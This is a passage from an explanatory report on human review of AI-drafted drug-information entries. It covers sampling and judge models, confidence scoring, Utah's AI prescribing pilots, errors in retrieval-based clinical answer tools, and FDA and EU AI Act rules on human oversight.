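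Samples also tend to miss rare, dangerous errors. Suppose one entry in 2,000 contains a tenfold dose error. A database the size of SafeRx would have about five such errors, but a sample of 240 entries would have only an 11% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore best for entries where an undetected mistake would do little harm.

### Using another model as judge

A second model can also grade the first one's drafts. This is cheap enough to do for every entry, but the second model may accept mistakes that a pharmacist would reject. The test of MEDAKA's judge model did not establish how often that happens.

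Wu and colleagues used a model in a similar way to decide whether AskFDALabel's side effects matched the human list. In their example, the model accepted "injection site reaction" as a match for "infusion-related reaction", although the first is local, such as redness or pain, and the second can affect the whole body and may be an emergency. With such matches counted, AskFDALabel found 93.9% of the listed side effects, up from 82.5%. Many of the additional matches were probably synonyms, but this one would have hidden a serious omission from a reviewer.

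A judge is more useful for sending additional drafts to a pharmacist than for approving drafts without human review, because approving a wrong draft puts the error into the database, while flagging a correct one adds a few minutes of review.

### Storing unreviewed entries at a lower rank

A database can also accept unreviewed facts but rank them below the others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TCMaster*, do this in a knowledge graph of traditional Chinese medicine with about 723,000 links between herbs, ingredients, prescriptions and other items. Each link has a score:

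| Source | Usual score |
|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Manually organised collections | 0.85 |
| Facts extracted by a language model | 0.70 |
| Links predicted by software | 0.30 to 0.60 |

Users can set a minimum score for a search. They can also rank chains of links by multiplying the links' scores, so a chain with one model-extracted link scores at most 0.665. An expert who confirms a link can raise its score and mark it as verified. This lets people find unreviewed material without mistaking it for reviewed material.

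An audit found that 95.5% of the model-extracted facts were correct, but the researchers kept the score at 0.70 to allow for invented facts. The scores are therefore not probabilities, though a doctor who saw "0.70" could reasonably conclude that three in ten of the facts were false.

The bigger problem is that the default score depends on the source rather than the individual fact, so a correct warning and an invented one both get 0.70. A minimum score of 0.80 excludes every model-extracted fact that nobody has verified, while a minimum of 0.70 includes them all, even the wrong ones. The ranking is also not entirely consistent, because TCMaster keeps existing scores from an outside molecular database, typically between 0.10 and 0.45. Some of that evidence therefore ranks below unchecked model-extracted text.

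Ranking would work in a drug knowledge base only if the prescribing software used it. Clinicians would probably understand a plain review status more easily than a number.

### Relaxing review in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review as a system gains experience. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

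1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Physicians check the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. Physicians check a sample each week.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and specifies that it is not a state endorsement of the technology.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an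 independent review. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Both pilots concern prescriptions, not reference entries, where one error can affect every patient on the drug. A wrong prescription affects a single patient, whom the company can contact. Acne prescriptions from a short list are also much alike, so results from the first 100 are a good guide to the next 100. Early results are a weaker guide for drug labels, which vary more.

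A knowledge base publisher could still move from full review to sampling, provided that the results determine when. Finding no errors in 100 entries is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.6%, or up to 0.7% for 500 entries. The publisher could set the highest error rate it would accept for each type of entry and review every entry until the results showed that the true rate was clearly below that limit. It might then review only a sample of interactions while still reviewing every dosing rule.

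Moving to a 10% sample too early would let most errors through. If physicians continued to disagree with 9% of Doctronic's recommended renewals, reviewing 100 out of 1,000 would find about nine disagreements and miss about 81. Not every disagreement is an error, but a drug publisher with a similar rate should keep checking every entry. It should also return to full review whenever it changes the model or the instructions, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

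### Is full review worth its price?

People who defend full review argue that it costs little for what it provides. Karp calculates that $219, the cost of curating one article, is less than 0.1% of the cost of the research behind a typical article. *Funding knowledgebases*, a paper on the protein database UniProt, also describes professional curation as surprisingly cheap. There may also be less work than it seems. In *On expert curation and scalability*, UniProt curators examined 500 randomly chosen articles and found only 19 with information they could use. They estimate that at most 2% to 3% of new biomedical articles need their attention, so experts can keep up. Drug labels may offer a similar saving, because many manufacturers sell the same substance and their labels repeat much of the same information.

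Comparing the cost of curation with the cost of research doesn't help a publisher much, though, because the publisher doesn't have the research budget. According to *Biocuration with insufficient resources and fixed timelines*, even EcoCyc, the project in Karp's calculation, has to choose what to curate because so many articles are published. Even if each article is cheap to curate, curating all of them may cost more than the project can afford.

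The argument against full review is that it leaves databases incomplete and out of date. Lector had 38 Evidence Packs for five medicines, or about eight per medicine, while MEDAKA extracted an average of 35 facts per leaflet. Eight facts are far too few for a prescriber, although review may not have been the main limit because Lector was still in development.

There is better evidence that human work goes out of date. Wu and colleagues compared AskFDALabel with a 2011 list in which people had classified drugs by their risk of liver injury. At least four of the 57 drugs in the list's "no concern" group now have labels that mention liver problems. This information was added to ketamine's label in 2021 and to metronidazole's in 2024. The list was a research reference that nobody had to keep current, so a commercial database should do better. But even if the readers had classified every drug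 correctly in 2011, the list would now mislead anyone who relied on it.

For a database the size of SafeRx, the case for full review is strong. Suppose its pharmacists reviewed only the 4,630 Tier 1 pairs, the 11% of other pairs on which two models might disagree, and a random sample of 300 from the rest. At five minutes per pair, this would take about 460 hours, 370 fewer than full review, but it would leave about 4,400 pairs unreviewed. Reviewing those pairs too would take one pharmacist about nine more weeks, which seems reasonable given how many patients one wrong entry can affect.

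Keeping the entries current is harder, because label changes continue as long as the database exists. A publisher that can't review every change promptly should review new contraindications first and show users which labels have changed since the last review. Selective review makes more sense for the remaining routine changes, and for collections so large that the alternative is no review at all.

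## Answers generated from validated content

Pharmacists review entries before accepting them into a knowledge base, but they do not see the answers a model later generates from those entries. Several publishers now let clinicians type questions in ordinary language and get answers generated from edited content.

As an invented example, suppose 1% of accepted entries are wrong, each answer relies on one entry, and the model misstates the entry in 3% of its answers. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 4% of answers will be wrong, and even perfect review of the entries would only lower that to 3%.

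### How a correct entry becomes a wrong answer

These products typically use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant text and a model writes an answer from what the search finds. Consider a French doctor who asks whether a patient on methadone can start citalopram. The pair is contraindicated, as an exception to the general French rule on methadone ("not recommended"). Suppose the knowledge base has one entry for the general rule, which lists the exceptions, and another for this pair. Both are correct, but the answer can still go wrong at every step:

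| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search finds the entry for methadone with citalopram | It finds only entries for methadone with other antidepressants |
| Selection | The software passes that entry to the model | It passes on only the general rule |
| Generation | The model writes that the combination is contraindicated | It drops the exception and writes "not recommended", or adds monitoring advice from an entry on another pair |
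| Citation | The answer links to the entry for the pair | It links to the general rule, which names both drugs but does not support the answer |

Retrieval errors are likely because the search favours text that resembles the question. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* explains that the closest match is not necessarily the best current evidence. The article also cites work by Javadi and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. The models blended the evidence into one answer instead of showing users that it conflicted. Editors can settle many conflicts before they store an entry, but a model that overlooks the word "unless" will still treat a general rule and its exception as contradictory.

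Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an older case in which a model's answer dropped a condition that limited where its source applied. The model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but the source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which use lower currents.

A citation lets readers catch such errors if they open it. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a popular American answer tool, gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, which is an improvement on early chatbots, but they did not test whether the references supported the answers. In the methadone example, the link would be genuine and the linked text would contain both drug names. This kind of apparent support led most of the physicians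 in Chanda and colleagues' experiment to give up a correct answer.

### Composing, quoting and looking up

A product can avoid some of these errors by quoting existing text instead of composing an answer. Wolters Kluwer's *AI-enhanced search* describes a feature of the reference work UpToDate that uses AI only to find relevant passages, which it then shows verbatim and highlights in the original article. The search can still pick the wrong passage, or one that omits an exception stated in the next sentence. But it can't change a dose or merge two entries, and the clinician reads words that an editor approved.

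A fixed rule is even more predictable. When prescribing software looks up methadone and citalopram, it shows the same stored alert every time, but a fixed rule works only for questions that someone anticipated. Wolters Kluwer (2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks which of three drugs (allopurinol, spironolactone or lisinopril) is causing a patient's breast enlargement. An interaction checker can't answer that, and a list of passages would leave the doctor to do the comparison. Composed answers are most useful for this kind of question, so rejecting them altogether would be a mistake.

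In some newer products, a model looks up drug information and then writes an answer from it. First Databank's MedProof server gives AI agents access to its drug database through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Pennic (2026), in *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge*, writes that this comes close to eliminating invented interactions and doses, but the claim comes from a product launch, not a test. Even when the server returns the right record, an agent that explains it in its own words can leave out a condition.

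The agent may also look up the wrong record, or answer from memory without the benefit of the database. In Artera's *MCP Explained* (2026), staff from First Databank and one of its customers explain that the protocol lets the agent decide which tools to use.

Wolters Kluwer (2026) describes a similar server for Medi-Span that supplies dosing guardrails and decision logic along with edited content. The guardrails and logic could be safer than text alone if a fixed rule compares the dose with the limit and the software shows the result unchanged.

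### What publishers check

UpToDate Expert AI, which Wolters Kluwer launched in September 2025, composes answers only from UpToDate's content. Since November 2025, that content has included about 3,000 topics from the company's drug reference, Lexidrug. Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers* describes links next to individual statements, a side panel with drug monographs, and a list of the assumptions behind each answer. A reader may be able to tell from the assumptions that the model misunderstood the question, but probably not that the answer omits an exception stated in the source entry.

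According to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical GenAI tools require experts-in-the-loop* (2025), experts check Expert AI by writing and reviewing the source content, scoring test answers, looking for hallucinations and variation between answers, and assessing user feedback. A language model also grades some of the answers.

Merative's *Can you trust AI in clinical decision support?* describes a similar process for the AI search in Micromedex. Clinicians and data scientists test it internally, multidisciplinary teams try standard sets of questions on it, and clinicians use it in their normal work while a safety panel monitors the risks.

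In December 2026, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which publishes American cancer guidelines, added an AI chat to its guideline website. Kariyawasam-Chavez (2026), in *NCCN Adds AI Search to Its Cancer Treatment Guidelines*, reports that the chat uses only NCCN's own guidelines and links each answer to the relevant decision tree and footnotes. A footnote can restrict a treatment to patients who have already had a certain kind of drug or who have a particular biomarker result. An answer that omits the footnote may recommend the treatment for a patient outside that group, but a pharmacist who follows the link can see the restriction.

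These descriptions of design are not evidence that the designs work. None of the organisations describes a person approving each answer before the clinician sees it, as a curation gate would require. That would hardly be possible for a popular tool. OpenEvidence claims more than 200 million consultations, according to Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026). At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 10,000 working years. Publishers can test a sample of answers instead, but that cannot establish that a particular answer is right.

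### ClinicalKey AI and an edited database

The most detailed comparison of generated answers with edited drug entries is *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026). It compares Lexidrug with Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI, which generates answers from the publisher's journals and textbooks. The researchers looked up 280 clinically important drug pairs in Lexidrug and asked ClinicalKey AI about each pair using a standard prompt.

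| Share of the 280 pairs | Lexidrug | ClinicalKey AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the combination | 39% | 62% |
| Advice to modify treatment | 39% | 11% |
| Evidence rated "high" | 23.5% | 85% |
| Time of onset given | 69% | 99% |
| Alternative drugs suggested | 54% | 99% |

The two products agreed on the mechanism in over 99% of cases, but the comparison had only two categories: one drug changes how the body handles the other, or the two drugs' effects combine. An answer could be in the right category and still get the details wrong.

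ClinicalKey AI gave much stricter advice. For example, acid-reducing drugs called proton pump inhibitors can cut the absorption of some cancer drugs by 40% to 60%, and ClinicalKey AI often advised against the combination. The researchers worry that this advice could leave patients with untreated symptoms or lead doctors to choose a less effective cancer drug.

The stricter answers may still be right. In Shareef and colleagues' comparison, Lexidrug (formerly Lexicomp) was much more lenient than Micromedex, so ClinicalKey AI might have looked much less strict if it had been compared with Micromedex.

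The evidence ratings are more worrying. The researchers suggest that ClinicalKey AI rates an article in a respected journal as strong evidence even if it describes only a few patients. A doctor who saw "high" might assume that large trials supported the warning. However, the prompt did not define a scale for "evidence level", so part of the gap between the two products may come from different meanings of the term.

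ClinicalKey AI also filled almost every field that the prompt requested. When Lexidrug's editors have no onset time for an interaction, they leave it out, but ClinicalKey AI can infer one from other information about the drugs. These unreviewed estimates may be useful, but the study counted only whether onset times and alternative drugs were present, not whether they were correct.

### Tools that search the literature or the web

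OpenEvidence composes answers from peer-reviewed articles instead of prepared entries, according to the product review *OpenEvidence*. It therefore has to interpret research that drug editors may not have turned into advice. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin tested it with questions about drug treatment. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that the tool made dosing errors for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, and summarised research that did not apply to a question about managing a miscarriage.

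WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), from an association of health science librarians in Wisconsin, emphasises that the study examined errors in how OpenEvidence summarised its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked. The kind of check that Lotan and colleagues carried out would not catch a misleading summary of a real reference. The Wisconsin examples show that such errors happen, but not how often they do.

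Pharmacy Times describes a test by Ipema and colleagues, who gave five chatbots 30 questions that drug-information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists scored the replies out of 25. OpenEvidence scored highest of the chatbots at 17.82, ahead of ChatGPT at 15.72, but all five scored significantly below the pharmacists' answers.

In the other study, Surbaugh and Moeller asked OpenEvidence and ChatGPT about doses of long-acting antipsychotic injections. OpenEvidence answered 95% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%. Since OpenEvidence gave only one wrong answer, the test must have had about 20 questions, and its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. Most of the tools' errors concerned what to do after a missed dose. Such advice often depends on how late the dose is and which injections the patient has already had, so there are more conditions for a model to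 omit.

General chatbots did worse in a New Zealand study, but its results are old. Yorkston, Borrie and Chin (2026), in *A real-world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, gave Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini 20 questions that a hospital medicines information service had answered. They ran the test in January 2024 and repeated it in May. In the first round, they judged four of Copilot's answers and two of Gemini's complete and safe enough to start managing the patient. They judged no answer a high risk for patients, and found no significant change in the second round.

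The most common fault was incompleteness, which affected 28 of the 40 first-round answers. Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, found something similar when they asked an older version of Copilot about 50 common drugs. Its answers averaged 89% for accuracy but only 77% for completeness. Omissions are a problem in generated answers as well as in extraction, and a clinician who doesn't already know about a missing warning has little reason to look for it.

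In an earlier abstract on the New Zealand study, Yorkston and colleagues reported that 12 of the 40 chatbot answers prompted the team to re-examine the pharmacists' own reply. Chatbot answers can therefore help reveal something a pharmacist missed, even if they are often incomplete.

None of these tests measured how often UpToDate Expert AI, Micromedex or an agent connected to MedProof departs from the edited entries it uses. It is reasonable to expect fewer errors than from a tool that searches the open web, because the source text is better and more consistent. To measure the rate, a publisher could write questions that can each be answered from a single accepted entry, and have pharmacists compare each generated answer with that entry. If 300 answers contained no errors, the true rate would plausibly be at most 1.2%. The questions should cover many rules with exceptions, because a test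 of simple facts would probably underestimate the error rate.

### When the accepted entry is wrong

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) provide good reason to doubt that a model would notice an error the reviewer had missed. They started with 203 questions about whether a treatment works better than an alternative, each accompanied by the clinical trials needed to answer it. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. They gave the resulting 809 items to nine models.

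The models could answer "uncertain", and without the trials they did so more often for the altered questions than for the originals. When given the altered trials, they mostly drew the same conclusion as they had for the real treatment, so they concluded that the bowling ball worked. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses showed no sign in their reasoning that anything was wrong. Some models identified a problem but explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material.

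Instructions to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with them, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered items than for the originals. On two small models, the researchers also tried having another model flag implausible evidence and showing each model the answer it had given without the trials. Both methods made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to follow the evidence. Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither did one trained on medical text.

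The study included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but none of the leading models of late 2026, which may be less likely to accept false information. It also altered the names of treatments, not doses or contraindications. But an accepted error in a drug knowledge base would usually be much harder to spot than a bowling ball. If a label's limit is 3 g a day and the entry gives 4 g, the number looks ordinary and gives a model even less indication of an error.

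Lector's pack EP-039 would be a particularly difficult case because it apparently records a contraindication as a gap in the label. If a reviewer accepted the pack, a model using it would probably repeat that the label does not address G6PD deficiency. It might even write that there is "no specific warning", which sounds reassuring.

If models relied less on their sources, they would sometimes reject correct updates, such as label changes made after their training. It would be better for the model to answer from the entry and separately flag any conflict with what it learned in training. A pharmacist could then check the flagged entry against the label. Mo and colleagues' results suggest that current methods would miss many errors, but correcting each confirmed error would fix the entry for everyone who uses it.

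Accepted errors can also spread further when several products share the same content. For example, NCCN has licensed its guidelines to OpenEvidence, according to The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform*. A mistake in a guideline could therefore reach users of both chats. Each answer may word the mistake differently, which makes it harder to find than a mistake in a stored alert with fixed text.

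Correcting an entry fixes future answers but not those that clinicians have already read. OpenEvidence can email users when there is an update to a question they asked, and publishers of drug databases could do the same for corrections. They would need to record which version of which entries went into each answer. When a pharmacist corrected a dose limit, the software could then find every clinician who had received an answer based on the old one.

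## What the law requires of human review

The US rules on decision-support software and the human oversight article of the EU's AI Act both focus on whether people can question the software's output when they use it. Neither requires a person to check a drug entry before publication. In the United States, software that lets people question its output can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it also meets three other conditions. In the EU, the oversight article will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

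### The four American conditions

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Decision-support software falls outside the definition if it meets all four conditions below. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a drug-interaction alert under the FDA's interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Condition | Drug-interaction alert |
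|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors | An alert that compares drug names meets this condition |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Approved drug labels and clinical guidelines count |
| It supports or advises a health professional | Interaction alerts count, but tools for patients do not |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, and so not rely mainly on the software | The alert should show where its advice comes from |

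The conditions are law, but the FDA's interpretation is not binding, and a company may meet them in another way.

Two of the FDA's examples involve the heart drug digoxin. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin is not a device if it meets the fourth condition. Software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device, because it directs treatment and supports an urgent decision.

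To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software point out missing patient data. Interaction alerts should also link to a trusted, current source, such as the drug labels on the website DailyMed. A system that shows the source and version of each entry, as PRISMA is meant to, already follows part of this advice.

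However, this condition concerns what the clinician can examine and does not address what a pharmacist examined before publication. A wrong entry with a good link to its source could satisfy it. The clinician might catch the error, but Chanda and colleagues found that most physicians abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one.

The FDA considers automation bias worse in emergencies, when clinicians have little time to consider other information, which is a good reason to regulate urgent uses more strictly. But participants in several of the experiments on automation bias followed wrong advice even though no real patient was waiting.

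### The closest thing to a content check

The FDA's reading of the second condition comes closest to requiring someone to check the content. Besides published studies and guidelines, the FDA accepts other information if someone has independently confirmed that it is accurate, reliable and supported by evidence, and that it leaves out nothing important.

Approved labels count as medical information, but it is less clear whether entries that a model extracts from them do. MEDAKA's model missed about one fact in eight, so a database of such entries could omit material information even if every label were complete. Such omissions would weaken a publisher's argument that its entries only restate the labels.

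The guidance does not specify who should verify the information or how. A pharmacist's documented review would be good evidence of verification, but approving drafts one by one does not reveal missing facts. To support a claim of completeness, the publisher would also need to compare a sample of labels with everything it had stored from them.

The FDA also recommends keeping the information up to date. A publisher with a long review queue could find this difficult, though a link to the current label would help.

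### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance. It reissued the new version on 29 January, correcting only leftover references to urgent decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains the main changes.

Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The FDA now considers urgency under the fourth condition, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the software's advice. Most such software therefore still counts as a device.

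The more important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may suggest a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual when revisions are more than minor (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

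The FDA's policy on single recommendations matters for generated answers, which often recommend one course of action. The policy is weak because it depends on a clinical judgement that only one option is appropriate, and the software may get that wrong. If a model omits an alternative treatment, its answer will look as if only one option were appropriate. In several of the FDA's examples, a health professional must review and finalise the recommendation, so the safeguard is again the person using the software.

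### Human oversight in the AI Act

The current text of Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

The article also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias. This applies particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, such as drug-interaction warnings.

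None of this requires a person to check every output. The article requires such checks only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and not for medical information. An organisation using remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although some police and border uses may be exempt.

A duty to make people aware of automation bias is also a weak protection. In the first Pakistani trial, physicians given flawed advice scored much lower than those given correct advice, despite 20 hours of AI training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty of awareness. An inspector can confirm that a screen displays a warning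 about over-reliance, but can hardly tell whether the user has it in mind. A test with planted errors would give the inspector something to measure, but Article 14 does not require one.

### When drug software is high-risk

Drug software can become high-risk through the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), one of the product laws to which the AI Act refers. Under the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system in this group is high-risk if both of these are true:

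- It is a medical device itself, or a safety component of one.
- The device needs a third-party conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements that involves an outside body.

The amendment defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger them. An AI component that warns about dangerous drug combinations would probably qualify, but one used only for convenience would not unless its failure could endanger patients. Whether a particular product needs outside assessment depends on the MDR, because adding AI to a device does not by itself create that need.

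A clinical version of SafeRx could fall under both laws, since Radu and colleagues already list clinical decision support among the website's purposes, along with research and education.

It is less clear whether the law would cover the model that drafts the entries. In SafeRx, GPT-5 drafts them before a clinician opens the website. If the clinical product only looks up stored entries, the drafting model is arguably not a component of it. But a wrong draft that a reviewer accepts can endanger patients just as a faulty component can. If regulators treated the drafting model as part of a high-risk product, Article 14 would also apply to the pharmacists' review of its drafts, and the review software would have to help them stay aware of automation bias. Otherwise, the article would apply only to oversight of the finished product, and only if that product counts as AI. It might, because the amendment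 lists expert and knowledge-based systems as AI technologies.

The Act's rule on data quality does not clearly fill this gap, because it covers data used to train, validate and test a model. A database that a finished product searches to answer a doctor's question is arguably none of these. Accepted entries might count as training data if a model learns from them, as Lector's model is meant to.

### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

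The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. Under the original Act, all rules would have applied by August 2027.

| Date | Rule or deadline |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the EU relaxed in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law gives equivalent protection |
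| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for medical devices and certain other products |

A European publisher that uses a language model to draft drug entries therefore has no duties under Article 14 in December 2026. It must still take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with the model, taking into account their knowledge and how they use the model. It does not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Training pharmacists to recognise the model's typical errors would be a sensible way to meet this duty, but a general course might also be enough.

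Some products could avoid Article 14 for much longer. A high-risk system put on the market before August 2028 will have to meet the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Adding new drug entries would presumably not count as a design change, but replacing the language model might. A publisher could therefore have a legal reason to keep an older model even if a newer one made fewer mistakes.

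The rules for medical devices may change again. The Commission's planned limits could cover Article 14, as long as they do not reduce the overall level of protection. The European Commission (2025) also proposed a revision of the MDR that would change the AI Act's list of product laws. MedTech Europe, which represents the device industry, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into device law, but the member states preferred to keep both laws in parallel and prevailed. The industry now hopes to use the MDR revision to reopen the issue. In June 2026, the member states still needed more work to agree on a position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*.

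### What a recorded decision proves

Records of a human review could become important evidence if a patient is harmed, even where no law requires a review before publication. For example, a pharmacist might accept an entry that gives a maximum dose of 4 g a day when the label's limit is 3 g, and a patient might then suffer an overdose because a doctor relied on the entry.

A log like the one in SafeRx would show whose account approved which text, and when. If the publisher also kept the source file, an investigator could check whether the label already gave the 3 g limit when the reviewer approved the text. If it did, the reviewer accepted a mistake. If the regulator lowered the limit later, the publisher may have been too slow to reopen the entry.

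The log would not show that the pharmacist read the label, and it might even suggest that the pharmacist did not. If one account approved 400 entries in an hour, the reviewer spent an average of nine seconds on each.

A publisher that wants evidence of careful checking has to record more than the reviewer's decision. It could keep the dose limit that the pharmacist entered from the label before seeing the draft, which would be evidence about that entry. It could also keep the reviewers' results on planted errors. These would show how well the review process works in general, but a reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors could still have been careless on the day they checked a given entry.

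The record can also make one person look more to blame than they were. It names the pharmacist who clicked "accept", but not the manager who set a quota of 400 entries an hour or the designer who hid the label behind three menus. Publishers should record the quota, the review instructions and the version of the screen with each decision. Otherwise, an investigator may blame the pharmacist for a mistake that the working conditions made likely.

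Finally, the publisher's log records what the publisher accepted, which may differ from what the doctor saw. If, a week before the overdose, the publisher had corrected the limit from 4 g to 3 g but the software company had not yet loaded the update, the doctor would still have seen 4 g. An investigator would therefore also need the prescribing software's record of which database version it used and which alerts it displayed.
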